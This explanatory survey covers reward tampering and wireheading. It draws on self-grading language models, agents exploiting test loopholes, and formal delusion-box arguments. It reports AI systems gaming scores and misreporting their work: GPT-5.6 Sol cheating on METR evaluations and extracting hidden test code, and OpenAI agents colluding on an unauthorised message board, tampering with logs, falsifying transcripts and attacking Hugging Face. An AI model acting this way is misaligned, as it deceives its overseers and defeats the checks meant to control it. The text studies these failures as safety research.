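Turner's position implies that a robot trained to clean will usually choose a clean floor with no score over a dirty floor with a high score. He has said that, to count as evidence against his position, a system would have to choose reward over completing its task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, after standard training that did not instruct it to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, not just find an unintended way to satisfy the written rule, which a system can do without caring about the signal.

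Cohen's position implies that an agent able to master unfamiliar tasks over long periods will take the proximal hypothesis seriously, test it when it would lose little by doing so, and then protect its reward. Since he applies this only to agents much more capable than people, a present-day system that leaves its reward channel alone is weak evidence against him. Such a system is better evidence for Turner, whose claim covers ordinary trained policies, but only if it understood that it could tamper and had something to gain by doing so.

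Under the selection model, reward-seeking should be more common where training covers many tasks and where the system already understands how it is scored. Honest work cannot show whether the robot has become reward-seeking, but its response to a change in its beliefs might. A robot that came to believe the camera now gave dusty floors higher scores would stop sweeping if it sought the score and continue if it wanted the floor clean. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure reward-seeking in language models using contrasting beliefs of this general kind.

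## What do trained agents do when they can reach their own reward?

Experiments can test whether trained agents behave like the ideal planner when they can reach their own reward. Researchers then have to distinguish between several possible explanations for the same bad behaviour. Suppose a designer trains the cleaning robot in a room with a camera low enough for it to reach, and later finds the floor dirty. The robot may have exploited a misspecified score or tampered with the reward channel. In either case, it may be following a habit that training strengthened or pursuing reward as a goal.

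Another possibility is that the robot failed to learn, and its behaviour earns less received reward than actually cleaning would. The ideal planner never fails in this way, so such a result is evidence about a learning algorithm, not about the value equations.

### Models that grade their own work

The simplest way to put reward within an agent's reach is to let the agent write the number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* did this with two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit sums, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and used a basic policy-gradient method, under one of three conditions:

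- in the control condition, the reward was an external measure of the answer's quality;
- in the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade;
- in the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, which the paper defines as the average grade minus the average measured quality, was about 0.92 on summaries when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect.

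More than half of the inflation therefore appeared without any incentive. Some of it may come from the quality measure, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score. The other 0.37 depends on linking the grade to the reward. It probably reflects worse summaries as well as higher grades, since quality was much lower than in the control condition.

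Inflation was much smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. On film reviews it was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition, and in the honest condition it was near zero or negative on both reviews and sums. The paper suggests that, early in training, a guaranteed reward of 1 is more attractive when the model has little chance of earning a high score honestly. A model could also inflate its grades and still be competent at the task, as Mistral-7B was when it got 75 per cent of its sums right.

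The dominance lemma predicts this behaviour when manipulation is free, certain and always available, but the models could have learned it without reasoning about it. The prompts were the same in the honest and selfgrade conditions, so they gave no information about whether the grade affected the reward. In the selfgrade condition, high grades always brought high reward, so training made them more frequent. The result shows a model gaining control of its reward channel through reinforcement alone. One could also call this a misspecified reward, since the researchers made the grade the reward and a model that gives itself a 1 does exactly what that rule rewards.

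Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation in these experiments. According to the paper, this would probably not be enough for a model that understood what else its grades could influence, such as whether it is deployed. The experiments covered only two small models, three tasks and a very simple form of manipulation.

### When a shortcut spoils learning

In Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the reset action gives an agent reward for clearing its three needs, but only up to a fixed total, and an optimal agent would still complete the task. Metoyer trained agents on the same tasks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run. Agents learned to solve the key-and-door task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, the count fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

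Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper by pressing the reset, and the records support this. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 27 per cent, depending on the setting, and in half of the settings they pressed it less often than chance. Their choice of actions stayed close to random throughout. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Their total discounted reward was about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

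He offers an explanation that he did not test. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which may keep its needs low and earn it most of the capped reward without any skill. Pressing also brings relief often and immediately, whereas the reward for reaching the goal is rare, so training mostly adjusts when the agent presses. The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, usually early, but only 7 of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed had begun to learn how to reach it. A cleaning robot in the same position would wander about and occasionally touch its lens, without learning to clean or to keep the lens covered.

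Charging the agent for each press changed the outcome abruptly. Without a reset action, all 20 runs in this setting solved the task.

| Cost of each press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The change occurred between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes the optimal agent's threshold of 0.0114. Metoyer had predicted that at a penalty of 0.1 the trained agents would keep tampering and only about 3 runs in 20 would succeed, so the remedy worked better than he expected. But designers can penalise only the shortcuts they have thought of and can detect. The cleaning robot gains 0.2 per step while its lens is covered, so any larger penalty would deter it, provided that something other than the camera can detect the covered lens.

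Agents trained on the task reward alone solved the key-and-door task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satisfaction signal raised this to 20 of 20, but when agents could also trigger the signal by satisfying their own needs, they solved the task in only 1 of 20 runs, fewer than without the signal.

The same experiments show that similar behaviour can have different explanations. Even without a reset action, some agents trained on the capped signal repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. When the needs grew fastest, this behaviour lost the agents reward. Their average discounted return was −0.94, because the other two needs built up in the meantime. Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for every pick-up, with no cap. All 20 runs exploited it, with about 297 pick-ups and a return of 77 per episode, when finishing the task could earn at most 1. These agents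 were exploiting a misspecified score, much as the boat in CoastRunners did, whereas the agents with the capped signal and the fastest-growing needs had learned a behaviour that reduced their own reward.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint that covers two tasks and essentially one configuration of one learning method. Metoyer calculated the optimal returns only after the experiments. He wrote down his predictions in advance, but readers have only his word for when he did so. He reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which makes selective reporting less of a concern.

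A reward found by automatic search can still be vulnerable to tampering. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) described candidate rewards by twelve numbers and used 1,560 training runs to find those that helped agents learn. He then retrained agents on the key-and-door task with one of the rewards he had found. All 20 runs solved the task without a reset action available, but only 4 of 20 did when there was one. Averaged over training, the success rate fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below the 29 per cent that agents achieved with no added reward. The search environment had no reset action, so the search could not reject rewards vulnerable to one. Metoyer advises designers to include the exploits they anticipate in the environments where they select a reward. This time he published his predictions in a public repository before the search began, but the tampering result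 still comes from one task and one learning method.

### Language-model agents in gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid games published in 2017. Several have two scores, an observed reward, which corresponds to received reward, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted, which corresponds to intended reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and first tested four existing models on them without further training. The prompts contained the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the reward.

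Tomato Watering is the game closest to the cleaning robot's situation. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Average scores over 100 episodes were as follows.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

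Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, they estimate that an agent could reach an observed reward of about 55, and the highest score in the table is a quarter of that. A planner that understood how the bucket affected reward and aimed to maximise it would have scored far higher. Since the prompts explained neither the goal nor the reward, a model might also have used the bucket without predicting its effect. These figures establish that the observations were corrupted, but they are weak evidence that the models were trying to corrupt them.

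Good scores can be equally misleading. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward because it did not avoid a tile that could shut it down, but its written reasoning showed it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Boat Race, a gridworld version of the CoastRunners problem, rewards an agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, although the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck in a loop, stepping on and off a single arrow. Its observed reward averaged 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.1 by completing laps, so the loop as GPT-5-mini played it was not a successful exploit. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did badly on both observed and hidden reward, which suggests incompetence more than gaming. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved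 with no stated goal.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward in four of the games, excluding Tomato Watering. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalised for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the models had poor observed and hidden rewards, without the gap between them that appeared later. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden in two of three runs.

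The researchers attribute this to poor exploration. They say a competent model finds the shortcut immediately and never tries the safe route. They tried a training method that assigns credit to individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and a bonus for varied output, but none of these changed the result. However, *Satisfied, Not Solving* points out that the shortcut in this game also earns the higher observed reward. An agent that explored perfectly would therefore still have a reason to take it. The score in Absent Supervisor is misspecified, and better exploration cannot be expected to fix that.

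Exploration matters more in Boat Race. The trained models settled into the back-and-forth loop and earned an observed reward of about 22, with a hidden reward near 0. If their episodes were as long as those in the untrained tests, completing laps would have earned them about 24. The observed reward is nearly the same for racing and for moving back and forth, so training is likely to keep whichever behaviour it finds first. Rule A had the same weakness when it gave full marks for the visible floor.

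A third game, Island Navigation, has no gap between the two scores, yet most of the models failed at it. The agent loses a point for each step and must reach a goal without entering the water, which would end the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering, though reaching the goal would have earned about 45. Negative rewards made an early end attractive only because these models had not found the better option. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably.

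The training evidence is limited to a few runs of each model. Because of the cost, Çağatan and Zhao stopped training the largest model on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race before it had fully converged.

### What a model learns from a flawed score

An agent that exploits one flaw may also have learned something it can use elsewhere. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried to measure this learning before it became visible in behaviour. They trained language models to write programs for competition problems, and used one with 14 billion parameters for their most detailed experiments. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, but the set of tests was incomplete and had three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The other two let a program interfere with the test run itself,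 which is closer to tampering than to gaming. To measure whether the programs worked, they used a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the flawed tests and less than 10 per cent on the complete ones. The pass rate on the flawed tests, which determined the reward, rose steadily to 86 per cent. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent around training step 100, then fell to 12 per cent. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of programs were hacks.

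At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about a fixed set of programs, and two other language models graded its answers. The model could judge whether a program solved the problem from about step 27, predict whether the flawed tests would accept a program from about step 47, and explain how a program might exploit those tests from about step 103. It did not begin hacking frequently until about step 164.

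Over the same period, the share of hacked programs that it treated as correct solutions in its reasoning fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200. The share that it acknowledged to be wrong rose from 11 to 74 per cent. The cleaning robot would show the same change if it at first mistook a black image for a clean floor and later knew that the floor was dirty. Honest mistakes can therefore explain some of the early hacks but few of the late ones.

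The answers also helped to predict later behaviour. Beigi and colleagues looked at saved versions of the model that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time but whose answers showed a thorough grasp of the loopholes. Twenty training steps later, these versions hacked 37 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for versions that had already been hacking 15 to 30 per cent of the time but showed little understanding.

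The researchers next copied the model at step 180, when about 40 per cent of its programs were hacks, and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the copies about the change.

- When they closed two loopholes, the model moved to the one that remained, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks.
- When they rewarded results on the complete tests, hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the model's answers showed almost the same grasp of the loopholes as before.
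- When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps of this correct training, hacking returned to 25 per cent within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps the first time.
- When they replaced the reward with random numbers, the model's grasp of the loopholes declined to about the level of an honest model.

A better reward thus suppressed the behaviour without removing the ability behind it, so an improvement after repairing a reward rule doesn't prove that the problem has gone. Nor does the result show that the model wanted reward. Beigi and colleagues describe what they measured as a capability, and a model could use the same knowledge to write programs that pass the tests honestly. Continued reinforcement would also produce the move to the remaining loophole, whether or not the model cared about its score.

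Evidence of wider effects is more tentative. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on exploitable coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. They gave each saved version of their own model questions, unconnected with programming, that elicit misaligned answers. The model's understanding of the loopholes accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers across versions. Both rose during training, so a common trend could produce much of this correlation. The researchers reply that understanding of the loopholes rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. This is consistent with the first causing the second, but a third factor that affected them at different times could also produce that order.

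The researchers came closer to a causal test within the coding task. They identified the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities and removed them. This reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and lowered general coding accuracy only slightly, from 61 to 59 per cent. It also increased ordinary failures, so they do not present it as a clean remedy. All of the training involved programming, with loopholes the researchers had chosen in advance.

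### Cheating in evaluations of frontier systems

Laboratory experiments use small models so that researchers can control the training. Reports on the most capable systems offer less control, but they cover the agents that people use. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard setup.

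| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Even the usual method gave a 95 per cent range of 5 to 40 hours, and METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating on tasks and fabricated research results in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

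These are mainly examples of gaming a score, and the rate may depend on the test as well as the model, since METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the post, but it says the review did not alter its conclusions. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

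A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a post with the same title, that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, were using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the evaluation. They then spent several days on coordinated attempts to make the scorer accept their cheats, and some attempts involved tampering with logs.

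*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on the website of the company noze, says that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It says METR reconstructed their motive as wanting to understand how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Motives reconstructed from transcripts should be treated with caution here, because the summary also says that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined had been falsified.

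This result is the closest of these to deliberate reward tampering. The agents tried to discover how the scoring process worked and to interfere with the records it used, which goes further than finding answers that a flawed rule accepted, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. No researcher had given these agents a reset button or asked them to grade themselves.

### Is any of this the pursuit of reward?

An evaluation score is not necessarily a reward. METR's tests, for example, produced scores for people to read. Unless a developer later trains the model on its results, a high score does not affect the model's reward, so an agent that follows the value equations has no reason to seek one. A model may still chase the score because training rewarded similar behaviour, or because it has come to care about scores in general. It may also interpret its task as getting a passing score, which is reasonable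 in many evaluations.

This last possibility makes the ExploitGym incident hard to use in the dispute between Turner and Cohen. Turner asks for systems that usually choose reward over completing their task. When the task is to satisfy a scorer, an agent that cares only about the task and one that cares only about the score will behave in much the same way. The agents tried to find out how the scorer worked, as Cohen's argument would lead us to expect of an agent that investigates the source of its reward. But his argument also requires the agent to then secure the signal for as long as it can, whereas the reported behaviour was an attempt to get particular cheats accepted.

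The self-grading experiment doesn't show whether a model would sacrifice summary quality for a high grade, because a model in the selfgrade condition could write a good summary and still give itself a high grade. Its poor summaries show only that training had stopped rewarding quality.

A more informative test would make the agent give something up. At γ = 0.99, a cleaning robot that pursues reward should accept up to 22 steps without reward to reach its lens, and refuse a longer wait. If it learned that the wait had changed, it should change its behaviour at once. A robot that covers its lens out of habit would need further training before it responded. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* responded to what they had to give up for a reset, but they had trained under that condition from the start, so their response could reflect either pursuit of reward or habit.

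## What goes wrong when utility is any other function of observed histories?

A designer might respond to reward tampering by removing the reward signal and giving the robot a utility function that depends on its camera frames instead. Suppose u(h) is 1 when the last ten frames in h all show a clean floor, and 0 otherwise. The robot has no reward to overwrite, but it can still reach a utility of 1 without cleaning the floor, by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens for ten steps.

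Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) describes the same weakness in AIXI, which optimises only the input it receives, not the parts of the world it cannot observe.

### Two worlds with one history

The history is the only input to the utility function. If two worlds return the same observations in response to the same actions, they produce the same history and so have the same utility, whatever the function is, even if the floor is clean in one world and dirty in the other.

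This becomes a reason to forge observations once the agent can choose them. Suppose utility depends only on the observations in the history, and a delusion box lets the agent choose all its future observations at no cost. Let S be the discounted sum of utility that a sequence of future observations would bring. An honest policy may lead to many different sequences, so its value is the average of S over them, weighted by their probabilities. With the box, the agent can pick the sequence with the largest S. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so

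value of an honest policy = E[S] ≤ max S = value of forging

Forging is strictly better if the honest policy has any chance of producing a sequence below the maximum. For example, if muddy visitors cause the ten-frame test to fail with a one-in-five chance at each step, honest cleaning is worth 80, while a photograph that has been in place for ten steps is worth 100.

The proof requires that the agent can forge its observations and that forging loses no more utility than doing the real task. If the robot could keep the floor spotless with certainty, both options would be worth 100, and it would clean if forging lost it even a little utility. So the argument shows that an agent with such a goal need not change the world to maximise its utility, but not that every such agent will forge its observations. Only the utility lost by forging can give it a reason not to.

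Expressing the goal as a probability distribution does not help. *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes preferences as a distribution g over observations and notes that any bounded utility on observations equals log g plus a constant. For example, if a clean frame has utility 1 and a dirty one has utility 0, g assigns 73 per cent probability to clean frames and 27 per cent to dirty ones. The photograph still supplies the clean frames that g favours.

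A human judge who sees only part of what happens can create a similar problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses training from human feedback in this case. In one example, several reward functions fit the judge's choices equally well, even when the training method accounts for what the judge could not see. Some of them give a high reward to a state in which the system has hidden a mistake. Training on such a function can select a policy that hides mistakes, although another policy scores higher on the true reward.

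### The goal-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses a test much like the ten-frame one. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the test and 0 at all other steps, and it can reach the goal only once. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/2.

Let m be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the test, and n the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. Each action brings one observation, so n is at least m. If the agent gives probability P to the existence of a box, using it is worth at least P · 2⁻ᵐ, while honest work is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent uses the box by the time

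P > 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ

They say this condition is easy to satisfy once the forged string is shorter than the honest action sequence. For the ten-frame test, m is 10. If the robot has to sweep for 20 steps before the camera can record ten clean frames, n is 30 and the threshold is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

This threshold is so low because the discount is steep. For a general γ it is γⁿ⁻ᵐ, which is 82 per cent at γ = 0.99, because a patient robot gains little by finishing 20 steps sooner. That figure assumes the robot must commit to one route. If the robot could find out in one step whether the photograph worked, and then go back to sweeping, a failed attempt would delay it by only one step and the threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. If the floor is already clean, n equals m and forging saves no time.

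A goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations that its test examines, so it cannot see whether something in the room is about to alter or destroy its program. Ring and Orseau consider two outcomes likely. The agent may first find a safe state in which it can use the box for long enough, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it may pursue the goal honestly, although it may prefer the box if honest pursuit is dangerous. The robot needs only ten steps of safety for the ten-frame test, but a test that required a year of clean frames would give it a reason to secure the room much more thoroughly.

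### Seeking predictable observations

The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau's argument relies on how many errors the agent makes while it learns. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, so the agent makes roughly log₂(1/ρ(q)) errors in learning a world q.

The agent can learn that it has a box after fewer errors than it needs to learn exactly which world it is in, because the worlds that contain boxes together have more prior weight than the true world alone. If the worlds with boxes had a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and the true world had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent would make about 10 errors learning that it has a box and about 1,000 learning which world it is in. Once it believes it has a box, it can program the box to show it a perfectly predictable sequence and make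 no further errors. For example, a prediction-seeking robot would cover its lens and correctly predict black frames from then on.

Such a robot has to look at the world to protect itself if anything threatens its program. But the world is harder to predict than a black frame, so looking lowers its utility. Ring and Orseau therefore expect it to find the delusion box "quite appealing".

### Seeking surprising observations

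Only one of Ring and Orseau's agents avoids constant use of the delusion box. Orseau had proposed an agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). In the version with the box, the agent's utility is −ρ(h), and it counts only the utility exactly m steps ahead, where m is now a fixed constant. (Adding 1 puts the utility between 0 and 1 without changing any choice.) Since ρ(h) is the prior weight of the worlds consistent with the history, the agent tries to rule out as many worlds as it can.

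Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, each containing a box. If the agent programs the box to show a photograph, it will see the photograph in all eight worlds, so it rules out none of them and their combined weight stays at 1. If it leaves the box alone and each camera frame eliminates half of the remaining worlds, three frames reduce the weight to 1/8. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. Their claim is about an agent that already knows its environment but still calculates its utility from the original prior, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

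The proof about forged sequences does not apply to this agent because its utility also depends on its actions. A photograph that the agent chose to display is unsurprising because it has a high probability given that choice, though the same image from an unaltered camera might be very surprising.

Hibbard adds the qualification in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent may prefer observations from the environment if it cannot predict them and the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that could do so might be more attractive than the world. If the box chose each frame at random from 256 images, three frames would reduce ρ(h) to about one in 17 million, compared with 1/8 for the camera. The agent would see only random images, which would not rule out any of the eight possible worlds.

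Random noise can distract this kind of agent even without a box. In one of Aslanides' demonstrations, a tile beside the agent's starting position produces random observations. The set of possible observations is so large that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. Two agents that seek improbable observations stop exploring and watch the tile. A third, which seeks information about which world it is in, ignores the tile and explores normally.

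The third agent measures information by how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about the world. In the example with eight worlds, three random frames provide no information, while three camera frames provide three bits. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that the two measures coincide when every candidate environment is deterministic, since an unexpected observation then always rules out at least one candidate. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent eventually act optimally, by their own measures, in every deterministic computable environment. The agents differ when the environment itself is random. Orseau and colleagues, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), show that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information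 and learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but such an agent does not seem to solve the designer's problem. The robot's owner wanted a clean floor, and a knowledge-seeking robot might take up the floor to see what is underneath. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised and that the agent could still do harm as a means to its goal. The agent also has a reason to protect its program, because an altered program might stop choosing informative actions. Unlike the reward agent, it cannot secure its utility just by surviving, because it must also keep learning.

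### Penalties for tampering

The knowledge-seeking agent uses the record of its actions indirectly, but a designer could use that record to punish tampering by giving utility 0 to every history in which the robot has interfered with its camera. If the robot can reach a history with positive utility without tampering, a robot that maximises utility will leave the camera alone.

It is hard to define "interfered with its camera" in terms of motor commands and images. An action in the history is only a command, such as raising the arm by 30 centimetres. The same command might dust a shelf in one part of the room and cover the lens in another. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) notes that a robot experiences only a sequence of actions and observations, and calls it inconvenient to specify a goal directly on that sequence.

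To penalise tampering, the designer has to decide in advance which of all the possible sequences of commands and images count as tampering. With only ten commands, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 commands, even before counting the images. No designer could list them all, so the penalty has to be a general rule, and the rule will cover only the methods the designer foresaw. A rule against touching the lens would not stop the robot from propping a photograph on a chair or moving a lamp so that glare hides the dirt. If the rule blocks 99 of 100 equally easy methods, the robot will use the remaining one.

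A broader rule could prohibit any movement near the camera, but the robot would then have to leave that part of the room dirty. The designer could also permit only sequences known to be safe. That would prevent unforeseen tampering, but it would also prevent useful cleaning methods the designer had not thought of.

Even a complete list could not distinguish two worlds that produce the same observed history. Suppose a command to slide a panel closes a cupboard in one house but moves a photograph in front of the camera lens in another. If the camera records the same frames in both houses, the histories are identical, and any penalty must apply to both or neither. To do better, the designer would have to make utility depend on what the robot infers about the panel, which requires a model of the world behind the observations.

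### Histories that end

A utility function can cause trouble even if the agent cannot forge anything. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can find and remove all the programs in AIXI's prior that stop producing observations, so the agent needs a utility for histories that end. A reward-maximising agent can add up the rewards it received before the end, but utility functions in general have no such default.

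Suppose the robot's goal is that the camera never shows a dirty floor, and a history ends after five clean frames. If the designer treats the end as death and counts the goal as achieved because no dirty frame appeared, the robot can guarantee success by switching itself off at once. The designer could instead treat the end as not knowing what would have come next, and assume the worst. The same history then has utility 0, because the sixth frame could have been dirty. If the goal is to see ten clean frames in a row at some point, both readings give the same utility once those frames have appeared, because nothing later can undo them.

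Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is the earlier example with a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2. Which policy is better there depends on the reading we choose. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, so always playing safe is worth 1.

An agent that always tries for 2 receives its reward at step t only if it has survived t attempts, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵗ. The reward's weight is also 2⁻ᵗ, so the greedy policy has a value of

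2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3

Trying for 2 once and playing safe afterwards is worth 3/4, so even one attempt is a mistake under the death reading.

In these figures, each step after the end counts as 0. If each such step counts as x instead, the greedy policy is worth 2/3 + 2x/3, which is better than the safe policy when x is above 1/2.

| Treatment of the missing steps | x | Always safe | Always greedy |
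|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Break-even point | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest possible reward | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Normalising means ignoring the possibility that the interaction ends and increasing the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In this environment, the greedy agent would then expect a reward of 2 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter mention this approach as an alternative to assuming the worst, and suggest that a philosophically justified version might exist.

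Under the ignorance reading, an environment that may stop is an incomplete description of what happens next. It stands for a set of probability distributions that differ in how they divide the missing probability among possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the expected utility under each distribution and take the lowest. With this rule and a suitable utility function, a program can calculate rising estimates that approach an optimal agent's value, though it may never be able to determine how close they are. If the designer assigns utilities to ended histories in some other way, such a program may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can happen with negative rewards under the death reading.

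Neither reading specifies which utility function a designer should choose. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth describes the paper as an early conference paper without complete proofs, and says he does not imagine it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### Goals that depend on the whole future

A utility function defined on entire infinite histories may leave the agent with no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can act or wait at each step. If it first acts at step t, it receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Acting one step later would always earn more, but waiting forever earns nothing. The agent therefore has no optimal policy, even though its preferences, unlike those of the short-sighted agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example,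 do not change over time.

The cause is a jump in the utility function. Waiting forever has a utility of 0, but waiting a million steps and then acting has a utility of almost 1. These two histories are identical for the first million steps, and a longer wait would make them agree for longer without closing the gap. A utility function is continuous if it has no such jumps, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of any history determines its utility to within any chosen margin.

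Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists when the sets of actions and observations are finite, as they are here. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the best possible. There are only finitely many choices for the first action, so infinitely many of these policies agree on one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on how to respond to each possible first observation, and so on for every later step. The choices they agree on define a single policy. By continuity, this policy's value is the limit of the sequence's values, so no policy can do better.

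A goal without continuity may still have an optimal policy, but the agent can have trouble acting on it. Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the floor eventually becomes clean and stays clean forever, and 0 otherwise. If the robot can clean the floor and keep it clean, it can get utility 1 no matter when it starts. Since waiting one more step never lowers the best utility it can achieve, it could put off cleaning at every step and never begin.

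Geometric discounting rules out these problems when utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. Everything after step n can add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the total. At γ = 0.99, the first 1,000 steps determine the total to within 0.005. With that discount, the agent in Wyeth and Hutter's example does best by acting at either step 10 or step 11.

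## Does it help to define utility over the agent's model of the world?

The robot's owner cares about the floor, but the utility functions considered so far depend on what the camera records and which commands the robot sends. In 2012 Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead. He begins with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. He formed this belief from what he saw and heard, but his judgement is about the dogs, not his present view of an empty room.

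### From a history to a utility

Hibbard's agent calculates utility in two steps. It first chooses the model that best explains its history:

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q)

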